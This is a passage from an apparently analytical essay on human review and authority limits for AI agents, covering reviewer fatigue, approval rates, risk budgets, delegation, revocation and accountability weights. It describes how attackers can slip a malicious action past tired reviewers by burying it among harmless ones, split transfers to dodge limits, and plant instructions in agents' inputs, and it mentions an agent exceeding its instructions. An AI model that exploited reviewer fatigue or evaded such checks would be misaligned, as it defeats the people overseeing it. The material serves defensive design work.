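So far every review has taken five minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, let the reviewer choose how long to look. If t minutes of review reduce the chance of a surviving error from p to p × e^(−κt), where κ is the reviewer's skill, then the cost to minimise is

θt + pL × e^(−κt).

Here θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything waiting behind. The best length is

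t = (1/κ) ln(κpL/θ),

and an action gets no review at all if pL is below θ/κ. This cut-off does the same job as (c + μ)/r, with θ in place of the fee and the slot price.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive θ from a queue in which tasks arrive at random and one team handles them. The average wait is inversely proportional to the team's spare capacity, so an extra minute of review adds much more waiting time when the team is busy. Longer reviews also make the team busier, which raises θ and shortens the reviews. The solution is the value of θ that is consistent with the review times it produces.

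In the numerical example, risky drafts become more common and the waiting time more than doubles. The cost of reviewing time rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the error probability below which the reviewer approves a draft without checking it rises with it, from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers therefore approve more drafts unchecked just when more of them are wrong. This can happen even when reviewers are diligent, because in the model it is the lowest-cost response to a crowded queue.

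The example may overstate the effect because it keeps the loss from an escaped error fixed. Each escaped error creates an average of 1.5 hours of rework for the same team, and congestion raises the cost of those hours too. If the loss includes this rework, accounting for the higher cost would lower the second threshold to roughly 20%.

If a five-minute review catches 80% of the shop's errors, κ in the formula is 0.32 per minute. Instead of spending five minutes on each of 96 actions, the reviewer could use the same 480 minutes to give each change of bank details 10.3 minutes and each order 1.5 minutes. The longer checks would catch 96% of errors and the shorter ones 39%. The 200 actions would then earn about $18,180 a day, compared with $14,368 when the reviewer checks 96 and releases the rest. Under the new allocation, a minute of the reviewer's time is worth about $12 and costs the shop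 $1.

Much of this gain depends on the exponential curve, which assumes reviewers find errors fastest in the first seconds of a review. A reviewer who needs a minute to open the order and find the price list will not catch 39% of errors in a minute and a half. Bartolucci and Vivo's general version also allows for errors that no amount of review can find.

The queue also affects whether delegation saves people any time. In another of their examples, a person needs an hour for a task. Checking a machine's draft takes half an hour, but the check misses errors in 15% of drafts, and these need long repairs later, which raises the average to 0.85 hours per task. Although this is less work than doing the task by hand, tasks wait longer than they would if people did everything, unless more than 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. A few very long repairs delay all the tasks behind them, and the lower average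 outweighs these delays only when the team is close to its limit.

### Reviewers who tire

Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers look less carefully because their time is expensive, but people also get tired. Turan models fatigue with a catch rate that depends on n, the number of reviews already done:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first K reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this model to the 125 labelled coding actions described earlier and varied the cut-off at which the guard escalates.

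| Capacity (K) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while escalating too many wears the reviewer out. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people; the study did not measure any reviewer's fatigue. The high percentages also partly reflect a test set with many hard cases.

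The shape also depends on the order of the reviews. In Turan's model, an extra review doesn't affect earlier ones. Even an exhausted reviewer stops 20% of the dangerous actions they review, while a dangerous action that isn't reviewed always runs. So if the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, escalating more actions could never let more dangerous ones through. Escalating more does harm when safe actions reach the reviewer before dangerous ones.

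The sequence of reviews can greatly affect how much the shop earns. Suppose the catch rate starts at 80%, falls by two percentage points with each review after the 96th and stops at 20%, while the fee stays at $5. If one reviewer hurries through all 200 actions in random order, the shop earns $10,570 a day, and the changes of bank details lose money. If those changes are reviewed first, the shop earns $15,618, which is more than it earns by releasing 104 orders unseen. Work that can wait until the afternoon is easy to sort, but an agent that pauses mid-task for approval sends its requests in whatever order they arise.

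An attacker can exploit this by hiding a malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time when the guard escalated 88% of harmless actions. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard. This comparison assumes that both guards escalate the malicious action, but a guard that escalates less often is also more likely to miss it.

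### How people respond to requests for approval

Recent figures from Anthropic give some idea of real catch rates. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

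A test with planted errors is much more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is in the same direction as Turan's curve, but the level is far lower from the start. Some of the decline may have another cause, since testers who approve everything quickly probably get through more requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not hurt them, and they might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic published the results in support of a product change that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, a principal who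 assumes a catch rate of 80% without measuring it could be badly wrong.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop's cut-off for a review would be about $37. Reviewing an order would gain only $3 after the fee. A reviewed change of bank details would still lose $469 on average, so the agent should not make these changes at all. At a catch rate of 5%, the cut-off would be $100, and reviewing orders would cost more than it saved.

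People seem to give larger decisions more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan out of preference rather than because they caught an error, but the gap suggests that reviewing a plan once could be more useful than reviewing many of its steps. Experienced users appear to move in a similar direction, approving fewer individual steps and interrupting more often when a task is complex, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

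Too many permission requests can also lead users to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with all permission checks disabled, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Turan's simulation doesn't include this option, so it leaves out one way heavy escalation can result in no review.

The automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. After a block, the agent tries another approach, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This reserves human attention for sessions in which the agent is blocked repeatedly.

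A check of this kind would suit the shop's 104 leftover orders. If it caught half of their errors, it would prevent losses of $3,120 a day without taking any of the reviewer's time. Anthropic's figures come from coding, however, so the owner would have to test the check on orders first.

### Questions the agent could answer itself

The shop's agent cannot reduce its need for review, but some requests to a person are avoidable. For example, an agent that lacks a delivery deadline might find it in old emails. Wang and colleagues study several agents that each lack one piece of information and share one person who can supply it. They cite evidence that this situation is already common. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run several agents at once and step in when one needs clarification, and Anthropic employees have built tools to sort competing requests from their agents.

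In each period of the model, an agent can search its records, do work that doesn't need the answer, or wait. It can also submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A controller tries to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, questions and answers. Answers are always correct and agents never guess, so the model accounts for lost time but not for wrong actions.

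Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated for each task separately is always optimal. Their example has three tasks, and a single search shows whether the records contain an answer.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total loss of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, which gives 7.36 rather than 7.65. A and B have not changed, but A will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C. A score that rates each agent separately therefore cannot give the right order in both cases.

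This result does not apply to the shop's ranking because the shop's reviews all take the same time and the agent cannot make any of them unnecessary. Wang and colleagues similarly find that, in their model, answering the most urgent question first is optimal once searching is useless and no other work remains.

To deal with the general case, they calculate the lowest possible cost Vᵢ of each task with a person to itself, and the lowest cost Vᵢⱼ of each pair that shares one. The difference,

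Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ,

is the price the two tasks pay for sharing. Suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing but wait, at costs of 4 and 1 per period. The less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The pairwise policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the separate costs and all the pairwise prices. In each period it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

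The policy is optimal when at most two questions remain open. Once no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum. While searching is still useful, there is no general guarantee. One can check a bound for each case, but this takes about as much computing as finding the optimum.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above at worst. It saved 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order. Most of this saving comes from weighing up each task sensibly rather than from the pairwise prices. Without those prices, the same calculation was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, though 21% above at worst. The prices matter more when there are more agents, saving 2.3% with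 four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

In a smaller trial, language models carried out purchasing tasks while a script played the person. When searching was expensive, using the prices saved an average of 11.2% if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11.2% average is weak evidence on its own because it comes from ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%.

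The model also suggests that a good agent may ask often. An agent with other work can do better by asking at once than by searching for the answer, because the answer may arrive while it works, whereas searching would interrupt that work. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of independent work. Letting agents withdraw a question once they have found the answer can also lead people to answer more questions, because it makes asking early less of a commitment, but the overall result is still better.

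The policy needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When these estimates were wrong, the average gap to the optimum stayed below 0.75% in the tests, but the gap reached 10.3% in the worst case, where the estimate of the person's availability was 20 percentage points too low. In that case, the simpler policy without the pairwise prices did better.

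## Limiting chains of delegation and series of small actions

A shop that reviews its riskiest actions first still judges each action by itself, so what gets reviewed depends on how the agent divides its work. Suppose the agent splits a $2,000 supplier order into fifty orders of $40. With an error probability of 3%, each has an expected loss of $1.20, far below the $6.25 at which a review pays for itself, so all fifty go out unreviewed. Their combined expected loss is still $60, enough to require a review if they were a single order.

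The threshold works for fifty unrelated orders, because checking them one by one would cost $250 and prevent $48 of losses, whereas a reviewer could check the whole split order at once for $5. The threshold itself is fine, but the rule wrongly counts each part of the split order as a separate action.

### Grouping linked actions

One remedy is to add up pL over all the actions that a single review could cover and compare the total with c/r. The sixth $40 order would bring the total to $7.20 and trigger a review. The owner must define which orders belong together, perhaps those for the same item or those that follow from the same instruction. If the definition is too narrow, an agent that spreads an order over several suppliers will avoid review. If it is too broad, one review can no longer cover the whole group. Sixteen unrelated refunds also have a combined expected loss above $6.25, but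 checking them takes sixteen times as long as checking one.

Some actions are harmful only in combination. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes cases in which one agent reads sensitive data and a later one writes it somewhere else. For example, a phone number ends up in calendar notes, or payment results reach an outside service. This can happen even if neither agent is malicious. Adding up separate expected losses would miss this harm, because the severity of the second action depends on the first. The proposed check therefore examines the session history and the data's origin as well as the action itself.

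### A budget for a period

Under a cumulative budget, every unreviewed action adds its expected loss to a running total, and the agent must stop or escalate if the next action would take the total over the limit. This works even if nobody recognises which actions are linked. The shop's $2,000 daily cap on unreviewed exposure is a budget of this kind, and the split order uses $60 of it regardless of the number of pieces.

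*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) develops this idea for fleets of agents. Trusted software outside the agent charges each action the loss that would remain after any refund or cancellation, taken at the 95th percentile. Because the agent does not set the charge, a compromised agent cannot pass off a non-refundable payment as refundable. An action goes ahead only if its charge fits within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole organisation.

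In one simulation, fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000 for an organisation willing to risk $250,000 a day. A price alert then made all the agents try to buy at once. With limits on individual orders only, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the permitted amount. With a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times that amount. The shared budget kept every run within the tolerance. It also stopped an attacker who tried to move $1.5 million in small pieces from moving more than $459,000, no matter how small the pieces were. An emergency stop that reacted to losses did worse than the shared budget, because even with instant detection the last purchases had already gone through and losses slightly exceeded the tolerance.

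The budget also blocked legitimate work. Only 14% of the purchases in the rush went ahead, and ordinary purchases then had to wait for the next period. Short periods limit sudden bursts but not slow attacks. A budget that reset each period let through 72% of an attack spread over three periods. The shop's cap of $2,000 a day allows $60,000 over 30 days, so an owner who could not afford to lose that much would also need a monthly cap.

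In the simulation, the 95th-percentile charge is 52% of the purchase price because purchases usually lose part of their value. This charge would not work in the shop, where actions go wrong at most 3% of the time, so the 95th percentile of their loss is zero. The agent could change bank details any number of times without using any of its budget. Expected loss and CVaR (the average over the worst outcomes) avoid this problem, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that their design does not depend on a particular risk measure.

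*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a risk budget within a single workflow. Before each step, the system compares the proposed action's estimated tail risk with the remaining budget. If the risk is too high, it generates and tests another action. These retries could undermine the limit when the estimates are noisy, because they tend to favour actions whose risk the system has underestimated.

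### Losses that strike together

A budget measured in expected loss does not show how bad a single day could be, because the expected loss is the same whether errors are independent or share a cause. Under the $2,000 cap, the shop releases 28 supplier orders a day without review. If their errors are independent, three or fewer orders go wrong on 99% of days, so a $6,000 reserve would be enough on those days. But a bad price list could again make every order go wrong on the same day.

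| 28 unreviewed orders | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,680 | $1,680 |
| Days without any loss | 43% | 97% |
| Days when $6,000 is not enough | 0.9% | 3% |
| Average loss on those days | $8,300 | $56,000 |

The shared cause also makes the agent look better for longer, since most days pass without an error. Weaker correlations matter too. If the errors of any two orders have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total loss from n orders is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For 28 orders, a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the standard deviation.

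There is some evidence that agents fail together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents that use tools. In one benchmark, an average of 84% of agents with different tasks took the same outside action after encountering the same planted malicious instruction.

Using models from several companies may help less than an owner hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models agree more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how far the models share mistakes, because the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have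 perfectly correlated errors without either being misled.

One way to reserve for joint losses is to limit the amount at risk from each shared cause. For example, the owner might cap it at $20,000 per price list, which would allow ten unreviewed orders from each list. Another way is to charge each order's CVaR to the budget. At the 5% level, this is $1,200 per order, or $33,600 for all 28. Because CVaR is subadditive, this sum is never lower than the CVaR of the total loss, however closely the errors are connected. But if the errors are independent, the CVaR of the total is only about $6,400, so much of the budget sits idle.

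Even this protection fails if the shared cause makes each loss larger than the amount charged to the budget. In a variant of the purchasing simulation, the price alert also reduced the recoverable share of a purchase's value from 75% to 25%. The average loss rose to 75% of the purchase price, while the budget charged only 52%, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system noticed the rush almost immediately. When it took five steps to notice a fifty-step rush, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never noticing.

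### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent may pass part of its work to other agents, which can delegate in turn. Attenuation is the requirement that authority passed on never exceeds the authority received. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft architecture without measurements, state it as four conditions on the authority that a parent agent gives to a child:

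- Permissions: the child may perform only operations that the parent may perform.
- Scope: the child may apply them only to data and resources within the parent's scope.
- Budget: the child's budget is no larger than what remains of the parent's.
- Expiry: the child's authority ends no later than the parent's.

Software can compare budgets and dates directly, but comparing scopes requires knowing what each one covers. For example, access to one customer's case is narrower than access to all support records, and each system needs its own rules for such comparisons. A child agent that needs broader authority than its parent has must get it from an independent source, because the parent can't delegate authority it lacks.

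The budget condition is not enough when several children work in parallel. An agent with $2,000 left could give $2,000 to each of three sub-agents. Each grant satisfies the condition, but together the sub-agents could spend $6,000. Sharma and Shah therefore also require the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent has left. Permissions need no such limit because, unlike money, they are not used up. Two sub-agents can both hold the right to read a price list without any gain in authority.

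The parent's own spending counts too. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that, for every agent,

own spending + sum of the children's budgets ≤ the agent's budget.

If every agent also stays within its budget, total spending can never exceed the budget at the top. The proof starts with the agents at the bottom. Each stays within its budget, so the combined spending of each parent and all the agents below it stays within the parent's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the top.

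The limits are harder to enforce than to state. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested a similar rule on 50 research tasks, each shared among three agents. No allocation exceeded the parent's budget, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) used 56,000 before the system stopped it. A single step can overrun the limit if the system checks only between steps. To enforce a strict limit, the system has to reserve the most a step could use before that step begins.

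Agents acting at the same time can also exceed a shared limit. If two purchasing agents check the budget when it covers only one more item, both may buy one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. An agent that retries a purchase after a timeout should also reuse the original request's identifier, since the first attempt may have gone through.

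*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a lost reply can cause overspending even when every allocation is correct. A parent agent is authorized to make two payments and delegates one to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the confirmation is lost, so the system assumes A has failed and returns A's authority to the parent. B then uses that authority to make a second payment, and A's original payment goes through afterward, so the workers make three payments when only two were authorized.

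Zhu and Wang keep the amount reserved until there is proof of whether the payment happened. If no proof arrives, the system writes the amount off and never releases it for reuse. This keeps spending within the limit, but can leave money unavailable after a fault. Their proofs assume that every payment passes through a trusted gateway, and their tests covered small models and simulated crashes rather than a working deployment.

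Attenuation limits what a sub-agent may do, but not how often it is wrong. If the shop's agent passes a $2,000 order to a sub-agent with a 6% error probability, all four conditions can hold while the expected loss doubles from $60 to $120. A budget measured in expected loss would account for the difference if the owner has a reliable estimate of the sub-agent's error rate, not just the rate the sub-agent reports.

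### Taking authority back

Withdrawing authority takes time because copies of it may exist in many places. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example with eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's authority before it can use a tool. Two receivers confirm that they have recorded a revocation, but one cannot pass it on. The four gateways behind it continue to accept the old authority, so the agent can still change files and a database. A receiver's confirmation therefore does not show that the agent has lost its access.

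Chains of delegation make authority harder to revoke if an agent can narrow its authority and pass it on without contacting the issuer, because the issuer may not know which agents hold a copy. According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, regards revocation across such chains as "largely unsolved".

Sharma and Shah recommend authority that expires quickly and, for high-risk actions, a live check each time. But an agent can do a lot in a short time. If an attacker took over the shop's agent and changed bank details once per second, a one-minute delay in revoking its authority would allow 60 changes and a possible loss of $3 million. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* compares the problem to keeping copies of data consistent across several processors and proposes limiting the number of operations rather than the time. If the agent had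 to renew its authority after every two changes, an attacker could make at most two more after a revocation, and the possible loss would be $100,000. At the shop's normal pace of 20 changes a day, the agent would need only ten renewals a day.

Revoking an agent's authority, or letting it expire, cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending information to someone, or stop a payment already on its way.

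### Earlier work on capabilities and risk budgets

Attenuation goes back to capability-based security, which Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966. A capability is a protected token that identifies an object, such as a file, and the operations its holder may perform on it. A program can give another program a capability with fewer rights than its own. The token limits the kind of action but not the total risk, since a program that may write to a file can do so any number of times.

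Risk-adaptive access control added a way to measure risk. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng and colleagues at IBM scored requests for classified information by multiplying the probability of a leak by the damage it would cause. The system grants low-risk requests and denies very risky ones. For requests in between, it requires safeguards and can count the risk against a limited allowance. These three bands resemble the shop's choice between acting alone, asking and not acting. Many modest risks can exhaust the allowance, so it limits accumulated risk, which a threshold for single actions does not.

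Database designers faced a similar problem with shared quantities. The 1986 escrow method reserves part of a quantity for each unfinished transaction, so that simultaneous changes cannot together break a limit. Zhu and Wang build on this method, as do Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, who also propose capabilities measured in units of risk. An agent would use up these capabilities rather than only present them. This would combine attenuation with a risk budget, but their simulation did not test it.

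### Accountability along a chain

After a loss, the owner may want to know how much responsibility each agent in the chain bears. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, whose optimisation sets the degree of authority, also divides up the responsibility. If the degrees along a chain of k agents are a₁, a₂, …, a_k, the accountability weight of agent j is

w_j = a₁ × a₂ × … × a_j × (1 − a_{j+1}),

and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. Each agent is responsible for the part of the decision that reached it and that it did not pass on.

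Suppose the owner gives an ordering agent a degree of 0.9, which gives a purchasing agent 0.8, which gives a payment agent 0.5. The weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and finally 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 again. They add up to 0.9, although a lemma in Sun's paper states that the weights always sum to 1. Writing out the sum shows the error:

(a₁ − a₁a₂) + (a₁a₂ − a₁a₂a₃) + a₁a₂a₃ = a₁.

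All the terms cancel except the first degree, a₁. The missing 0.1 is 1 − a₁, the share of the decision that the owner kept. The lemma omits this share, so an audit that relied on it would assign the owner's part to the agents.

The corrected sum also shows that no agent's weight can exceed a₁, since no weight is negative and the weights add up to a₁. Sun's published limit is 1 − (1 − A)^k, where A is the highest degree in the chain. In the example, this limit is 0.999, while a₁ is 0.9. The published limit is valid because it is never below A, and A is never below a₁, but there is a mistake in its proof. Sun claims there that w₁ is at most A(1 − A), which is 0.09 in the example, but w₁ is actually 0.18. Sun plans to test the limit on 10,000 random chains. There should be no violations, but that result would not fix the proof.

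If the weights determine who pays, whoever runs an agent could avoid responsibility by having it delegate all its authority. The agent would then have a weight of zero, even if it chose a careless sub-agent.

### Sharing losses across a network

Economists have studied how to divide losses so that everyone has a reason to keep the total low. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) models firms linked by contracts. When a disruption forces one firm to cancel a contract, the other party must cancel one of its own, and so on until the chain ends. Each firm chooses which contract to cancel, much as an agent might choose which sub-agent gets a task.

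Suppose firm S can cancel its contract with A or with B. Cancelling the contract with A causes an immediate loss of $100, but A must then cancel another contract at a loss of $900. Cancelling the contract with B causes a loss of $150 and no further loss. If each firm pays only for the loss it causes directly, S chooses A to save $50, and the total loss is $1,000 instead of $150.

Gudmundsson and colleagues look for payment rules that satisfy four axioms. For each axiom, they give a rule that violates only that one.

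- Efficient implementation: when every firm minimises its own payment, the result is always a path with the lowest total loss. This excludes charging everything to the first firm, because the later firms would have no reason to choose well.
- Realised-loss dependence: payments depend only on losses that actually occurred. This excludes setting a firm's share by the largest loss it could have caused.
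- Pairwise collusion-proofness: no firm can change its choice in a way that leaves it and another firm better off as a pair. This excludes giving every firm on the path one fixed share and dividing the rest among the others.
- Scale invariance: if all losses double, all payments double. This excludes reducing the first firm's share as the total loss grows.

Only fixed-weight rules, in which each firm always pays the same fraction of the total loss, satisfy all four. The fractions may depend on the structure of the network but not on the losses, and every firm with a choice must pay a positive fraction. One proposal divides responsibility equally among the possible paths and then equally among the firms on each path, leaving out the final customers. In the example, S pays 50% and A and B pay 25% each. S would pay $500 if it chose A and $75 if it chose B, so it now chooses B, but A still pays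 $37.50 for a loss it had nothing to do with.

In simulations of a supply network with 90 firms that could be liable, total losses were about 50% higher when firms paid only for direct losses. Under the fixed weights, 74 of the 90 firms paid less on average, but some well-connected firms paid more.

Sun's weights differ in assigning responsibility only to the agents in the chain. Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that in some networks, no rule that charges only those on the path can satisfy both of the first two axioms. This matters if agents choose their sub-agents and the weights determine payments, but it matters less if the weights are only a record for auditors. The theorem doesn't cover a chain in which nobody has a choice of path. The only path is then always the cheapest, and even a rule that charges each firm for its direct losses satisfies the axioms.

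Fixed weights may also give firms too little reason to take care when care costs money. In the model, choosing between paths costs firms nothing, so even a small share of the loss is enough for them to choose well. If B could prevent an expected loss of $150 with a $50 check, it would skip the check, because its 25% share of that loss is only $37.50.

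## Revising authority as evidence accumulates

So far, we have assumed that the shop's owner knows how often the agent gets each kind of action wrong. In practice, the owner has to estimate these rates from the agent's record and should revise the agent's authority as the record grows.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose the agent completes n actions without an error. If errors are independent and the true error probability is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

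p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Under the cost rule, the agent may act alone if p is at most c/(rL), so it needs about 3rL/c clean runs, a number that grows in proportion to severity.

| Action | Highest error probability for acting alone | Clean runs needed | Time at the shop's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | 15.6% | 19 | Part of one day |
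| Supplier order | 0.3125% | 960 | 5.3 days |
| Change of bank details | 0.0125% | 24,000 | 1,200 days |

Even a good agent could easily fail the last of these tests. If it averaged one error in 8,000 changes, which is just good enough, it would have only a 5% chance of making 24,000 changes without an error. To have a 50% chance, it could average no more than about one error in 35,000.

Runs completed before an error can still count as evidence. With one error in n runs, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the agent would need about 38,000 runs in all. Resetting the count to zero requires more runs than this if the error comes late and fewer if it comes early. An agent that starts again after an error on its 100th run needs only 24,100 runs in all, because the reset erases the error as well as the successes.

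Informal rules require much less. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that ten clean approvals, a common standard for letting an agent stop asking, cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. In the shop, that record would not justify even a $40 refund without approval. Their system, a product of their employer, calculates the required number of runs from the failure rate an operator will tolerate. It keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and action type, and 13 of its 33 action types always require approval, whatever their record. An owner who cannot wait 1,200 days might reasonably treat bank details the same way.

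### Averages and upper bounds

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior belief about p and updates it with each result. The usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which works like a record of α errors and β successes. After n actions with f errors, the average estimate of p is

(α + f)/(α + β + n).

If α = β = 1, every error rate is equally likely beforehand, and ten actions without an error give an estimated error rate of 1/12, or 8.3%.

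Expected loss is proportional to p, so an owner who wants only to minimise expected cost can use this average in the cost rule. The agent would then need 5 clean refunds, 318 clean orders or 7,998 clean changes of bank details, about a third of the earlier figures. The Bayesian 95% upper bound with this prior is also about 3/n, so the reduction comes from using an average instead of an upper bound. An owner might still prefer the upper bound for actions with the largest potential losses, because an estimate that is too low affects every later action of that kind.

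Two priors with the same average error rate can also require very different amounts of evidence. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) both put the average at 1% before any evidence, but the agent needs 7,900 error-free changes of bank details under the first and only 790 under the second. The second requires fewer because it gives much more weight to the possibility that the agent is almost perfect. Nobody can check whether that weight is justified without the long record the prior was meant to replace.

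### When the model or the task changes

An agent's record describes one model with particular instructions and tools, working on a particular mix of cases. If the shop replaces the model, or the agent starts dealing with foreign suppliers, 24,000 earlier clean runs don't directly show how often the agent will fail now. The owner can count each old run as a fraction of a new one, but has to guess the fraction.

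Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, offer a more precise method, which reruns the new model on the logged inputs and compares its actions with the old ones. Where every action in a case matches, the old outcome still counts. The remaining cases need new runs, similar cases from the log or a worst-case assumption. The method assumes that nothing else has changed, such as a tool or the kind of customer, and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows about the change of model.

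Suppose the new model agrees with the old one on 95% of the shop's past cases. In the worst case, it gets the other 5% all wrong. For refunds, the error rate would then be at most about 6%, well below the permitted 15.6%, so the new model could keep its authority. For bank details, 5% is 400 times the permitted rate, so someone would have to check the cases where the models differ, which is 1,200 of 24,000 past changes, though Zhao and colleagues show that checking a random sample of them can be enough.

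### The agent's own work and the corrected work

Azevedo, whose allocation of scarce oversight appeared earlier, lets old evidence fade continuously. Let s be the agent's true success rate and σ the estimate of it. Then

dσ/dt = η(s − σ) − δ(σ − σ₀).

The first term is learning, which pulls the estimate towards the truth at rate η as results arrive. The second is forgetting, which pulls it back towards a starting value σ₀ at rate δ. The estimate settles where the two balance:

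σ = (ηs + δσ₀)/(η + δ).

In Azevedo's example, η = 10, δ = 2 and s = 0.80. With σ₀ = 0, which assumes no competence until the agent demonstrates it, the estimate settles at 0.667. With σ₀ = 0.5, it settles at 0.750. Both estimates stay below the true value of 0.80, however long the agent works.

This bias is a reasonable precaution for moderate targets but makes very strict ones unreachable. At these rates and with σ₀ = 0, even a perfect agent would never score above 0.833. To reach the 99.9875% required for bank details, it would need η to be about 8,000 times δ. If η is the shop's 20 changes a day, the record would have to keep its evidence for about 400 days, during which the model would probably change.

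Review, by contrast, inflates the agent's record. If the agent's own success rate is σ and reviewers correct a share r of its errors, the success rate of the finished work is σ + (1 − σ)r. With σ = 0.667 and r = 0.70, this is 0.90, which is 35% higher than the agent's own rate. Azevedo calls this masking. In the simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave the agent 36% too much authority.

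Azevedo measures masking as the ratio of the two success rates, which can make it look harmless when an agent is already accurate. The shop's agent gets 97% of orders right, and review raises this to 99.4%, a ratio of only 1.02. But review also cuts the error rate from 3% to 0.6%, so if the owner removed the reviewer because of the corrected record, expected losses would be five times as high.

An agent's authority to act alone should therefore depend on its work before reviewers correct it. The corrected work shows whether the agent and its reviewers together are good enough to use at all. Azevedo recommends logging both versions whenever one party hands work to another.

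The agent's record before correction is harder to obtain. If the agent gets 3% of orders wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they will correct 2.4% of orders. To estimate the agent's error rate, the owner has to divide the correction rate by the catch rate, which itself needs testing. A count of approvals is even weaker evidence. Testers in Anthropic's coding study rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, an agent that was wrong every time would have a 23% chance of getting ten approvals in a row.

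### How long an agent can run before someone steps in

An agent that has earned its authority may get worse as its surroundings change. Azevedo estimates how long it can run before its work falls below a required quality:

T = (C − q − λH)/μ.

Here C is the best quality the system can sustain, q is the required quality and μ is the rate at which quality declines. H is the unpredictability, in bits, of the workflow's routes, tool use and timing, and λ is the quality lost per bit. The numerator is the system's margin for error, and dividing it by μ gives the time until the margin runs out.

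Azevedo applies the formula to a partly reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items. The best quality is about 0.86, and subtracting the target of 0.75 and a complexity penalty of 0.046 leaves a margin of 0.064. With a decline of 0.012 per period, the system can run for about 5.3 periods before the margin runs out.

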